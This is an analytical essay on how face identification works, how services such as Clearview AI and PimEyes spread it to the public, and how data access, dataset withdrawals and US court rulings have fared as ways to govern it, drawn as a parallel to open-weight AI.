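# Governing face identification after it has spread, and what this shows about open-weight AI

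## How face identification works and what it means to govern it

Face identification means finding out who a stranger is from a photograph. Software compares the face with a large database of faces and returns the ones most like it, usually with a link to each picture's source. For many years the users were police forces, border agencies and a few other state bodies. Today companies such as PimEyes sell searches to anyone by subscription, and models good enough to do this are free to download.

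Once thousands of people have a copy of a face identification model, no government can withdraw it. Governments, courts and companies can still act on the photographs it searches, the app stores that distribute it and the card networks that process the payments. Regulators are in a similar position with open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Face identification spread earlier, so there is already a record of what people tried and what happened. Understanding that record requires some knowledge of how a search works and what would count as successful governance.

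### From a photograph to a name

A search begins with detection, in which software finds each face in the picture, crops it and straightens it. A neural network then turns the cropped face into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Developers train the network on millions of labelled photographs until pictures of the same person land close together and pictures of different people land far apart. In *SoK*, a survey of tools for evading such systems, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) trace the usual training method to 2015, when researchers began to optimise directly for the distance between different people's embeddings.

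The trained network contains no list of names, and it works on people who were not in its training data. Anyone with a copy can use it on any collection of faces.

That collection, called the gallery, holds stored face embeddings, each with a link to its source. The software scores how similar the new embedding is to each one in the gallery and drops candidates that score below a threshold set by the operator. In an example from *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk by Grother, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the eight best candidates score between 3.142 and 0.016. With the threshold at 3.0, the software returns one face, which an automatic gate might accept with no human check. With the threshold at zero, it returns all eight, and an investigator looks through them. Grother also sketches a search on Clearview AI, which supplies police forces. The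 search finds nothing at a threshold of 45, but when the user lowers it to 42, the same photograph and gallery produce two leads.

At this point the searcher may still not have a name. A police gallery usually pairs each face with an identity, but a face search engine, which takes a photo of a face and returns web pages showing the same face, doesn't need to. According to *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?* (Lewandowski, 2025), PimEyes stores an embedding for each picture along with the address of the page it came from, and shows its users thumbnails and links. The user opens the page and finds the name in the text around the picture.

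Lewandowski, an information scientist in Hamburg, concluded in a report for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch that police could not compare a face with pictures on the open web without building a database. After a query came in, a live search would have to visit every page, download every picture, compute its embedding, compare it and delete it. Google's searchable index alone held 400 billion documents in 2020, and Lewandowski estimates that results would take months or years, by which time the web would have changed. A provider therefore has to collect the pictures beforehand and keep the result. If it keeps its own copies, deleting a photo from the original website does not delete it from the provider's gallery.

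### Verification and face analysis

People often use "facial recognition" for several different things. Face verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks or a traveller's face has to match a passport. Wenger and colleagues treat it as identification with a gallery of one. The same kind of network serves both purposes, so banning the network itself would take away phone unlocking along with the search for strangers.

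Other software sorts faces into classes, such as age bands or emotions. It needs no gallery and doesn't identify anyone. NIST tests face recognition and face analysis in separate programmes, and *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) presents age estimation as part of the analysis programme. A law against emotion recognition can therefore leave face identification untouched, and vice versa.

### The arithmetic of false matches

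However good the network, some pairs of strangers score above the threshold. The false-match rate, f, is the share of comparisons between two different people that do so. If a gallery holds N faces and the person in the photograph is not among them, a search returns on average

f × N

wrong candidates.

If the false match rate f is 1 in a million, a shop that checks customers against a watch list of 1,000 faces gets 0.001 wrong candidates per search on average, or one false alarm per thousand customers. The same software searching 3 billion faces, roughly the number of pictures Wenger and colleagues report for Clearview AI in 2020, returns 3,000 wrong candidates per search. The right person may be among them, but the user has no practical way to tell. If f is 1 in 10 billion, the same gallery returns 0.3 wrong candidates per search, which is few enough for a person to review.

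The number of false alarms also depends on the number of searches. Grother gives the example of a casino that screens its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with f at 1 in a million. Each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false alarms.

A provider can lower f by raising the threshold, but the search will then miss more true matches, such as a very old photo or one in bad light. Grother adds that some algorithms keep the false-alarm rate per search roughly constant as the gallery grows, so f × N describes the typical case but not every algorithm.

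The chance that a search returns *at least one* wrong candidate follows a different formula:

1 − (1 − f)^N

When f × N is far below 1, the average number of false matches and the chance of at least one are nearly equal. At f × N = 0.3, the chance is about 26%. That figure assumes that comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match. The average is f × N even without that assumption, provided that f is the true rate for this particular face against the people in this particular gallery. An average of 0.3 could mean that about a quarter of people searched get a wrong candidate or two, or that three in a hundred get ten each and everyone else gets none.

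Look-alikes make false matches fall more unevenly across people. Someone whose identical twin is in the gallery will match the twin at almost any threshold that still catches true matches. Identical twins make up about 0.7% of the US population by Grother's figures, and siblings can also produce false matches. Web galleries make the problem worse because they hold many pictures of the same person, so a look-alike with twenty photos online can add twenty wrong candidates to a single search. Raising the threshold removes chance resemblances long before it removes twins and other close look-alikes. Klare (2025), a researcher at the vendor ROC, suggests in the talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* that algorithms may never separate identical twins and that other data about the person will be needed to do so.

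Demographic groups are a milder and much more common case of the same thing. Grother gives false match rates for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics at a fixed threshold. About 1 in 16,000 comparisons between different Polish men aged 20 to 35 produced a match, compared with about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. In a gallery of 1,000 people from the searched person's own group, a search would return on average 0.06 wrong candidates for the Polish man and about 14 for the Nigerian woman. NIST had reported in 2019 that false matches were more frequent for women, for East Asian and African faces, and for the very young and the old, with large differences between algorithms.

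The make-up of the gallery then multiplies the effect. In another of Grother's examples, a gallery holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false-match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the small group, 1 in 10 million within the large one, and zero between people from different groups. A thousand searches for people who are not in the gallery produce 200 false positives if those people are from the small group and 8 if they are from the large one. A single average for the whole system would hide this difference.

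Human review catches some of these errors, but not reliably. Grother considers software far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or short of time. His examples of what can go wrong include the mistaken arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face searches.

### How accurate the best systems are

NIST runs the standard tests. Developers submit compiled software, and the agency runs it on private photographs. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, explain the two error rates the agency reports for searches. The miss rate is the share of people in the gallery whom the search fails to return above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of people not in the gallery for whom the search returns somebody above the threshold. Either rate means little without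 the other, since raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Both error rates are now very low on good photographs. In the February 2023 round of NIST's tests, the French company IDEMIA scored 99.88% on police mugshots with a gallery of 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In July 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The newest results are from IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which announced in August that it led the 12-million mugshot test and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives rankings but no absolute error rates.

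If an algorithm keeps false alarms to 1 search in 1,000 with 12 million people in the gallery, the formula above gives a false-match rate of about 1 in 12 billion per comparison. The rate of 1 in 10 billion that makes a gallery of 3 billion faces usable is therefore plausible for the best current software with good pictures.

Grother has also tested face identification on himself. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people, then searched for it with ten algorithms, using other photos of himself. Pictures in deep shadow, a full profile and a driving-licence photo from 2021 all returned the portrait in first place with a high score. A few photos still caused trouble. One did not return the portrait in the top 50, and with another, only one algorithm found it, at rank 15. He concludes that a search with a leading recent algorithm will succeed every time if the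 person is in the gallery and the photo is not too old, has not been manipulated and is of decent quality.

Each of those conditions affects accuracy. Ageing makes young people harder to identify. Clearview AI's 2024 algorithm, searching a gallery of 1.6 million, missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years after their enrolment as young teenagers. Pose matters less than it used to. Klare reports that several algorithms put the right person first about 95% of the time when they search for a side view among 1.6 million people. On video, Hom and colleagues compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. Misses fell from 26% to 1% in a public space and from 24% to 3% in a sports arena. News crews' footage of celebrities, in which people rarely face the camera, remained difficult, though the best miss rate fell from 62% to 20%.

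A face search engine works under rougher conditions than most of these tests. Developers submit prototypes for testing, as NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* explained in 2019, and a subscriber may get something weaker. Pictures on the web vary in quality, and the galleries are far larger. But a search engine needs only one good hit, so missing any single picture hardly matters for the many people who have dozens online. If someone has no pictures in the gallery, even the best algorithm returns nothing useful. Whether a stranger can identify a person now depends more on the gallery than on the software.

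### What a provider needs, and where a lever can act

A company that wants to sell searches needs four things.

The model is the easiest part of a face identification system to get. Training one from scratch takes millions of labelled faces, but Wenger and colleagues note that many users, including large companies and government agencies, buy or license one that is already trained.

Building the gallery takes more effort because it requires crawling the web. Pictures contain no links, so the crawler has to find them through the pages they appear on. Lewandowski counts only Google, Microsoft, Yandex and Baidu as having a nearly complete index of the web, but a face search engine can work with a much smaller one. PimEyes listed 900 million pictures in 2020, and Clearview AI now advertises more than 60 billion.

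Computing and indexing come next, and they take less time and hardware than one might expect. ROC (2025) reports searching 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware. If search time grew in proportion to the number of records, searching 3 billion would take about six minutes on the same hardware, or 1.45 seconds on 250 times as much. Building the index takes more computation. NIST's 2024 video test allowed software at most 1.5 seconds on one processor core to turn a still image into an embedding. Even at that speed, a thousand cores could process 3 billion single-face images in under two months.

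Finally, a provider needs a way to reach paying users, which means a website or an app, and a way to take their money. Only a few companies supply app stores and card networks, and a great many providers depend on them, which makes these services chokepoints. The gallery and the payment channel are also complements, which are the other things a model needs before it can do harm.

A lever here is any action by a lawmaker, court, company or individual that changes how much people use a capability or how much harm it does. The levers people have tried on face identification affect some of these parts more than others.

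| Lever | Part it mainly acts on | What it tends to leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Data access (websites block or sue scrapers) | Gallery | Pictures already in the gallery |
| Bans on building or using a service | Gallery and channel | Providers beyond the country's reach |
| Liability (lawsuits, settlements) | The provider's money, and through it gallery or channel | Providers with no assets to seize |
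| App-store removal | Channel | The provider's website |
| Payment cut-off | Channel | Other ways to pay |
| Restricted access (a provider chooses its customers) | Channel, or the model if its developer never publishes it | Rivals who choose otherwise |

Most rows in the table concern the gallery or the channel. Restricted access is the only one that concerns the model, and it applies only before the model is published. Computing has no row because face identification needs little enough of it to rent almost anywhere.

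### What counts as a lever that works

It is easy to call any measure a failure so long as someone, somewhere, can still run a face search. By that standard every lever fails, and the standard is useless for choosing between them. A lever counts as effective here if it brings about at least one of five results:

- The service disappears.
- Fewer people reach it.
- It costs more, in money or in trouble.
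- Its features change, for instance because the provider stops returning pictures of children.
- Victims receive compensation.

These results benefit people to different degrees. Compensating one victim helps the next only if the cost changes the provider's behaviour. A higher price may deter a curious neighbour but not a determined stalker, so use can fall by half while the worst harm barely changes. Changing features can completely protect one group, such as children, while overall use keeps growing.

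Displacement, the movement of providers or users to another channel after one closes, makes all of this harder to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that a store removes an app with 10,000 paying users, of whom 6,000 continue through the website and 1,500 switch to a rival. The store would record a 100% fall, but use would fall by only 2,500 people, or 25%. Providers also move to a new country, company name or web address, and an observer who tracks only the old name will mistake the move for a closure. Private companies seldom publish the figures needed to measure these shifts.

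The other difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without a lever. Suppose a provider has 100,000 subscribers when a regulator fines it and 120,000 a year later. If it would otherwise have grown to 200,000, the fine reduced its subscribers by 80,000, even though the total rose. But the figure of 200,000 is a guess, because there is only one company and one history to observe. Levers also tend to be used together after a scandal, when news coverage is advertising the provider, which makes it very hard to tell which of these changed the subscriber numbers.

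Social scientists usually address this problem by comparing the target with a similar company or country that the lever did not touch. Displacement distorts this comparison too. If users of the targeted service move to the untouched rival, the rival's growth inflates the estimate of what would have happened without the lever, and the lever looks more powerful than it was. The firmest evidence therefore comes from results directly traceable to the lever, such as a payment to victims or a feature that a provider removed because a court ordered it. Counts of visitors or downloads are weaker evidence, especially when nobody has checked where the missing visitors went.

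## How the capability spread from states to anyone with a photo

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from a few holders to many, until no single holder can withdraw it. A capability can be invented, published or leaked without diffusing. An engineer may never show an invention to anyone, a laboratory may publish a method that nobody outside has the data to use, and a leak may give one copy of a model to one outsider, whom a court can still find and order to delete it. A capability has diffused if a determined user could do the same thing elsewhere within a week of its largest provider closing.

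For face identification the answer was no in 2000, and it is yes today.

### From state programmes to a Russian app

Governments paid for much of the early research and ran the tests that measured progress. *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014) gives the error rates of the best system in each of several US tests, with the threshold set to allow one false match per 1,000 comparisons. The best system missed 54% of genuine matches in the Defense Department's programme in 1997, 2.6% in a 2006 test and 0.3% in a 2010 test. That false match rate is still far too high for searching a large gallery, but the miss rate had fallen more than a hundredfold in 13 years, and searches of much larger galleries were becoming practical.

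Police forces also had the named photographs that a search needs. The FBI's database held 640 million photos by 2020, according to Eurozine's *The end of anonymity*. Private individuals had nothing comparable until social networks grew. Acquisti and colleagues note that people took about 100 billion photographs in 2000 and put almost none online. By 2010 Facebook's members were uploading 2.5 billion a month, often with the names of the people in them.

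In 2016 the Russian company NtechLab released FindFace, an app that gave the public access to a good face recognition model. It compared an uploaded photo with profile pictures on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, where most profiles carry a name. Within weeks some users were identifying women who had appeared in pornography and sending the pictures to their relatives. NtechLab closed the public service in 2018 to focus on selling to businesses and the state, and Moscow's street cameras later ran its software.

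The closure did not take face search away from the public for long. In July 2020 the data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg (LfDI) warned in *Gesichtserkennung in Europa aussetzen!* (2020) that Clearview AI, PimEyes and FindFace were ending anonymity in public places. Clearview AI and PimEyes were newer than FindFace, and anyone could use PimEyes.

### Clearview AI and PimEyes

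Hoan Ton-That founded Clearview AI in New York in 2017. Its crawlers copy pictures that contain faces from social networks, news sites and public registers (Vlačihová, *60 miliard tváří*). The gallery stores these pictures with a description of the source page and sometimes a location. Clearview's customers are police forces, government agencies and intelligence services, though early on some were private companies. Few people had heard of the company before the New York Times described it in January 2020.

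By then Clearview held more than 3 billion photos, nearly five times the FBI's collection. The gallery passed 60 billion by May 2025, doubling about every 15 months. States had become customers for a gallery that a private company had built and could sell to anyone it chose. Clearview is now trying to automate what an investigator does after a match. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* describes InquiryIQ, a prototype that looks online for the matched person's addresses, employers, aliases and associates. Clearview says it is still testing the tool and has not released it to police.

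PimEyes offered the same kind of search to everybody. Two Polish programmers founded it in 2017, according to Michigan Public (2023). Laufer and Meineck identify them in *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity* as Łukasz Kowalczyk and Denis Tatina, graduates of a university in Wrocław who started it as a hobby. The company said its gallery held more than 100 million faces in 2018, 500 million a year later and 900 million by April 2020. Anyone could then upload a photo without paying or registering. A subscription of 16 to 23 euros a month added links to the source pages, and PimEyes said only about 350 people had one.

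Laufer and Meineck tested PimEyes on 94 members of the German parliament. They took screenshots of speakers from parliamentary television, many of them at an angle, and shrank each face to the size of a stamp. Their program submitted all 94 in under five minutes, and PimEyes returned other photos of the right person in 93 cases. The web is full of pictures of politicians, so the test is better evidence of how well the matching handles poor images than of the risk to a private person. The case of a Frankfurt banker whom the reporters call Dylan better illustrates that risk. A search with the photo from his professional networking profile returned only two results, but one was a party photographer's snapshot from an LGBT boat party eight years earlier, which he had forgotten.

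Two years later the service did just as well on a dozen New York Times journalists who had agreed to take part. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of PimEyes, Which Performs Facial Recognition on Public Photos* quotes the result that PimEyes found photos of every one of them, even when the uploaded picture showed the person in sunglasses or a mask.

PimEyes's founders sold the company in 2020, and it now belongs to a Georgian businessman, according to Biometric Update's *Complaint filed against PimEyes in UK*. By October 2023 it claimed nearly 3 billion faces and about 118,000 searches a day, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children’s faces* (2023). In Biometric Update's *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025), its director, Giorgi Gobronidze, reported 3.5 billion "photographic indexes" and a team of 12, and announced a tool for searching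 online videos. All these figures come from the company, which switched from counting faces to counting "photographic indexes", so they show its scale better than its rate of growth.

Gobronidze also denies that PimEyes uses biometric matching, saying that its indexes record general features of an image, such as shapes, colour and contrast. But PimEyes advertises "advanced face recognition technology" on its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, and a program that finds the same person in different clothes, light and settings has to rely on features of the face.

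In October 2026 the service was still online. Koever (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, found it offering a German subscription for 32.90 euros a month, covering up to 75 faces a day.

State agencies now use these public services too. British detectives uploaded a mugshot of Richard Burrows, a child abuser who had been in hiding for more than 27 years, to PimEyes, which returned a photo of him at his retirement party in Thailand. An Australian senator complained that the country's federal police kept using Clearview, PimEyes and FaceCheck.ID, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes sees use by Australian police*. In the United States, Senator Marsha Blackburn objected instead that people were using PimEyes to identify immigration agents.

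### The small services of 2025 and 2026

PimEyes now has many smaller competitors. FaceCheck.ID searches social media, mugshots, news and videos in exchange for credits (*Reverse Image Search*). FaceSearch offers a free trial and plans from $5 a week (*Find where your face appears online*). *Face Search* (Mazi, 2026) reviews a different service with almost the same name, which sells single credits and shows a free preview before the customer pays. IBTimes UK's *Best Face Search Engines for Social Media in 2026* (2026) also lists face2social and Social Catfish, though the article reads like promotion.

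Outsiders cannot easily tell how many separate galleries these sites use. FaceCheck.ID sells an API, a connection through which other programs can send it searches, and PimEyes sold one in 2020, so a new site can offer face search without crawling the web itself. If several brands rent the same gallery, closing it would stop them all, while closing one brand would leave the others running.

Every such service also receives photographs from its users, which can accumulate. In 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found more than 9 million image files, about 450 gigabytes, that the people-search company ClarityCheck had left on a server without a password. *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the company restricted access only after the magazine WIRED contacted it in July, although Fowler had alerted it earlier. ClarityCheck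 says the files were not public because visitors needed an unlisted address to reach them, but Fowler had found the addresses in the site's own code.

According to Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026), the files included pictures of children, and a second fault exposed email addresses and phone numbers. ClarityCheck had promised to delete images after 14 days, but some were older than that, as Information Security Buzz noted.

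ClarityCheck invites customers to identify anyone in a photo, although it says it does not use facial recognition. A leak exposed photographs and contact details from its files but gave nobody a new ability to search. The files included people who had never used the service, because someone else had looked them up.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these companies could draw on published research. The training method that researchers adopted in 2015 came from Google, whose FaceNet paper trained a network on photographs in groups of three. Two of them, A and P, show the same person, and N shows somebody else. Training adjusts the network until

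d(A, P)² + margin < d(A, N)²

where d is the distance between two embeddings and the margin is a fixed minimum gap. Google trained FaceNet on between 100 and 200 million pictures of about 8 million people. It published the method and kept the pictures and the trained network to itself.

An independent programmer, David Sandberg, soon released a version of FaceNet with networks already trained on public photo collections. In 2018 Jiankang Deng, Jia Guo and colleagues published ArcFace, which assigns each person in the training data a direction in the embedding space. If θ is the angle between a photo's embedding and the right person's direction, ArcFace scores the photo as though the angle were θ + m, with m about 29 degrees. This penalty forces the network to group each person's photos more tightly than it would need to just to tell the training faces apart, which also helps it recognize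 people who weren't in the training data. The InsightFace project, which Guo and Deng maintain, distributes code and trained models that follow this method. A complete set of models takes up a few hundred megabytes.

InsightFace lets anyone, including companies, use its code, but limits its trained models to non-commercial research. Such terms seem to have had little effect. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) looked for models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft photo collection that only permitted non-commercial research. Of the 21 code repositories they found offering such models, three kept the restriction and 18 replaced it with a licence that allowed commercial use. On discussion sites, programmers told each other that nearly everyone assumes a licence on the data does not bind a model trained on it. Peng and colleagues call this part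 of their evidence anecdotal. It is also very hard for outsiders to prove which model a company runs.

Without a gallery, though, a downloaded model can do little more than compare two photographs or sort a family's holiday pictures by person.

### Two experiments, thirteen years apart

In work first presented in 2011, Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman of Carnegie Mellon University studied how well an outsider could identify people by their faces using public photos and commercially available software. They had to build their own galleries of photos to match faces against.

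Their first experiment tried to identify members of a dating site who used pseudonyms. The researchers collected the names and main photos of 277,978 Facebook profiles that seemed to belong to people in one American city, using only what a search engine showed. Commercial software called PittPatt found 110,984 faces in the photos and compared them with the photos of 5,818 dating profiles from the same area. The roughly 500 million comparisons took 15 hours on four rented processor cores. Human graders then rated the best match for each dating profile. At least two-thirds of the graders rated the match likely or definite for 369 profiles (6.3%), and a simple majority did so for 610 (10.5%).

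Nobody could verify those matches because the dating site's members had hidden their names, and the graders agreed only moderately, so some of the matches may have been look-alikes. But the researchers may also have missed some correct matches, because they used only one Facebook photo per person and considered only the top match, and many of the daters were probably missing from the gallery.

For the second experiment they set up a webcam in a campus building, photographed 93 volunteers walking past, nearly all of them students, and searched for them among 353,234 faces from the college's Facebook network. Each search took about three seconds. All three graders agreed that the ten best results included the right person for 29 of the 93, or 31%. Volunteers who looked through matches from a smaller gallery recognised their own face a third of the time. Perfect software could have found at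 most 89%, because some volunteers did not belong to the college network.

The researchers then used the Facebook profiles of the 29 to guess five of each person's interests and the first five digits of their Social Security number. Eighteen of the 29 answered a follow-up survey. On average, 3.7 of the five interests were right. The first five digits were right within two attempts for three people and within four attempts for five. The sample is small, but blind guessing would get the digits right within two attempts about three times in 100,000.

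Acquisti and colleagues called this a "democratization" of surveillance and expected the remaining limits to loosen. They thought the main limit was the supply of photographs labeled with the correct name. They also suggested that search engines might one day index faces as they index text, so that users would not have to collect pictures themselves.

PimEyes had opened face search to anyone with a photo by 2024, when two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed what it made possible. Their project, I-XRAY, connected shop-bought camera glasses to an existing face search engine and public records. It could produce a name, phone number, home address and relatives' names in under two minutes. In a video, Ardayfio greeted a stranger at a station by name and mentioned a charity through which they had supposedly met. *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer,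 2024) reports that the coding took four days and deciding whether to publish the video took a month.

The I-XRAY demonstration provides much weaker evidence of how often such a search succeeds than the Carnegie Mellon study does. Henkel and Kremer give no success rate, and a video naturally shows the cases that worked. I-XRAY is better evidence of how much work identification takes. The Carnegie Mellon team had to gather hundreds of thousands of pictures before it could identify anyone, whereas the students gathered none.

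The students did not release their code. They wanted to warn people, and alongside the video they published instructions for removing one's face from search engines. Ardayfio argued that the people who now know such a tool exists outnumber those who would misuse it by several orders of magnitude. But one stalker can do serious harm, while a warned person can only opt out of the engines that allow it, and the students conceded that engines without an opt-out might appear.

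Some evidence suggests that the demonstration also encouraged imitation. Gobronidze says that PimEyes received 53 requests to connect its search to other software in the month after the video, against seven in the whole previous year, or about ninety times the earlier monthly rate. Some of the requests may have been harmless, and the count comes only from PimEyes. Keeping the code private could not have prevented much imitation, since it took only four days to write. But anyone copying the project still needed a gallery, and PimEyes could refuse access to its own. By mid-2025 it had blocked more than 150 accounts for breaking its terms.

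### What happened when publishers withdrew face datasets

Between 2019 and 2020, a large company and two universities took down three well-known photo collections they had published for training neural networks. Nobody was selling searches of these collections. The publishers acted voluntarily and the original locations were well known, so if a release can ever be undone, these should have been.

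MegaFace was a face dataset from the University of Washington. Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace*, counts 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 people, taken from the albums of 48,383 users of the photo site Flickr. The owners of 69% of the photos had prohibited commercial use, but companies and government agencies downloaded the dataset thousands of times. Those who requested it included Europol, the Turkish police, Google and Clearview's founder, Ton-That. NtechLab, the company behind FindFace, also used it. The university stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, saying that its research challenge was over and that upkeep was a burden, but this did not affect copies that others had already downloaded.

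Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in the spring of 2019, and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people on its campus, at about the same time. Fortune (2019) reported that IBM, Alibaba, Nvidia and the Chinese surveillance suppliers SenseTime and Megvii had all cited Microsoft's collection in their research. To trace what happened next, Peng and colleagues read a sample of about one in five papers that cited either collection or something made from it.

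In that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or datasets derived from it 54 times, and DukeMTMC or datasets derived from it 73 times. If the sample is typical, the totals across all papers that year were about 270 and 365. The researchers treat their counts as lower bounds because they could not find every derived dataset and did not look at use outside published research.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
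|---|---|---|
| Original files after withdrawal | Still on two public archives | No copy found |
| Datasets made from it, still available | 5 | 2 |
| Repositories with trained models, still available | 20 | 0 |
| Uses in the sampled 2020 papers | 54 | 73 |

As far as Peng and colleagues could find, the original DukeMTMC files did disappear, yet researchers went on using the dataset more than Microsoft's. They mostly used a cropped and relabelled version that someone else had made for a related task.

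Researchers probably kept using the data partly because the publishers withdrew it quietly. Microsoft told a journalist that the research challenge was over, and its website then showed only filler text. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in public, but the dataset's page stopped loading without explanation. Researchers who found copies elsewhere saw no notice telling them not to use the data. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend clear notices and checks by the conferences that publish the research. Nobody had tried either on these datasets, so the study's results provide little evidence of how well a well-publicised, clearly explained withdrawal would work.

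Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen since Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories that used it. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports four GitHub projects still using it in December 2022. That search used Google to look for the dataset's name, so it could easily have missed projects that the earlier one caught. Developers had also moved on to newer and larger collections from the web, such as WebFace260M, which appeared in 2021. If the fall is real, it may have had as much to do with these better alternatives as with the withdrawal.

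Deleting a dataset also leaves the models already trained on it usable, because they do not need the photos to run. The 20 repositories with MS-Celeb-1M models were still online two years after Microsoft took the photos down.

### What lasts and what goes stale

Nobody can recall the published methods or the downloaded models, and for practical purposes nobody can recall the training datasets either. A model copied in 2019 works as well today as it did then, on any computer, with no further contact with the developer.

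A gallery needs constant updating because people post new photos and websites close or change their addresses. A match whose link no longer opens may never lead to a name. In 2018 PimEyes said that it was analysing more than a terabyte of photos a day. If each photo were 200 kilobytes, that would be 5 million photos a day. At that rate, going through the 900 million faces it had in 2020 would have taken about six months, and going through 3.5 billion would take nearly two years.

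A provider that switches to a better model generally has to process its whole gallery again, because embeddings from two different networks are generally not comparable. PimEyes says it keeps no copies of the photos. If that is right, it has to fetch every picture from the web again for each such upgrade, and it loses any that are no longer online.

A gallery loses its value slowly when nobody updates it. Grother's 2004 portrait was the top match for a photo from 2021, so someone who stole a large gallery today could keep identifying many of the adults in it for well over a decade. Young teenagers become much harder to match within ten years, and anyone who first appears online after the theft would not be in the gallery. A provider that can no longer collect new pictures would also become less useful over years, losing track of young people first.

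## Data access: can the supply of faces be cut off?

Limiting data access means keeping photographs out of the gallery. The search service then has fewer faces to search, even if it stays open and the model is unrestricted. Websites can block scrapers, which are programs that copy their content automatically. Individuals can take down their own pictures, ask a search engine to remove them, or alter them before posting.

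The case for the lever comes down to four claims:

1. A gallery needs a supply of fresh photographs.
2. Most of those photographs sit on a few large platforms.
3. The platforms can refuse access to scrapers.
4. Courts will enforce the refusal.

If all four were true, a handful of companies could starve every face search engine without anyone touching a model.

### How far a gallery depends on a few platforms

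Galleries need fresh pictures, but they become outdated slowly. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) cites older research in which a system that had pictures of someone at 20 could still recognise them at 30. If every platform blocked scrapers tomorrow, it would at first mainly benefit teenagers and people whose pictures are not yet online.

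It is less clear that most pictures sit on a few platforms. Clearview AI took its first 3 billion from "millions of websites", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Twitter, Google, Venmo & Facebook ask Clearview to stop mining their data*. The big platforms were among them, but their share is unknown. Photos from these platforms matter beyond their number because they usually come with a profile and a name, which is why Acquisti and colleagues built their galleries from Facebook.

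But some of the most damaging pictures are elsewhere. The boat-party snapshot of the Frankfurt banker that PimEyes found came from a party photographer. Local newspapers, sports clubs and company staff pages also publish named faces, and few of them have engineers to block a scraper or lawyers to sue one.

### The letters to Clearview AI

The New York Times exposed Clearview in January 2020, and within about three weeks most of the large platforms had told it to stop taking photos from their sites. They mostly did this through cease-and-desist letters, which are formal demands that usually threaten legal action. These letters are not legally binding, but they can later help prove that the recipient knew it had no permission.

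Twitter was the first to write to Clearview, in the week after the article. It told the company to delete everything it had taken, including anything it had already passed to others (O'Brien, 2020, *YouTube, Venmo demand AI firm stop taking facial data from sites*). On 4 February Google, on behalf of YouTube, also told Clearview to stop scraping and to delete what it had taken (Engadget, 2020, *Google tells facial recognition startup Clearview AI to stop scraping photos*). The payment service Venmo, whose users also post profile pictures, announced its letter a day later. LinkedIn was still looking into the matter that day and had sent a letter by the next day.

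Accounts differ on what Facebook did. Axios' *Tech giants hammer facial recognition startup* (2020) lists Facebook among the companies that sent cease-and-desist letters. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says Facebook asked Clearview for details and then "demanded" that it stop, without sending a formal letter.

Clearview did not publicly back down. Ton-That claimed a right under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to use pictures that anyone can see, and the company's lawyer compared Clearview to Google's search engine. Deleting Twitter's pictures would have been technically easy, because the links in the gallery show which faces came from there. There is no public sign that Clearview did this, and none of the platforms appears to have sued it over the letters. Its gallery grew about twentyfold over the next five years, so the letters plainly did not cut off its supply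 of faces, though the growth does not prove that it kept copying from the same sites.

### What US courts have decided

The platforms may have hesitated partly because the leading case was going against them. hiQ Labs sold employers analyses of their staff based on public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn told it to stop in May 2017, and hiQ sued two weeks later for the right to continue. The main legal question was whether hiQ had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the principal US anti-hacking law, which forbids access to a computer "without authorization".

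The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with hiQ twice, most recently in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022). The judges sorted computers into those open to everyone, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. They placed public LinkedIn profiles in the first group, where there is no access barrier to break through. The court distinguished an earlier case that Power Ventures had lost after it kept entering password-protected Facebook profiles despite a cease-and-desist letter. The hiQ ruling was preliminary. Because losing the data threatened to put hiQ out of business, the company only had to raise serious questions to keep its access while the case went on.

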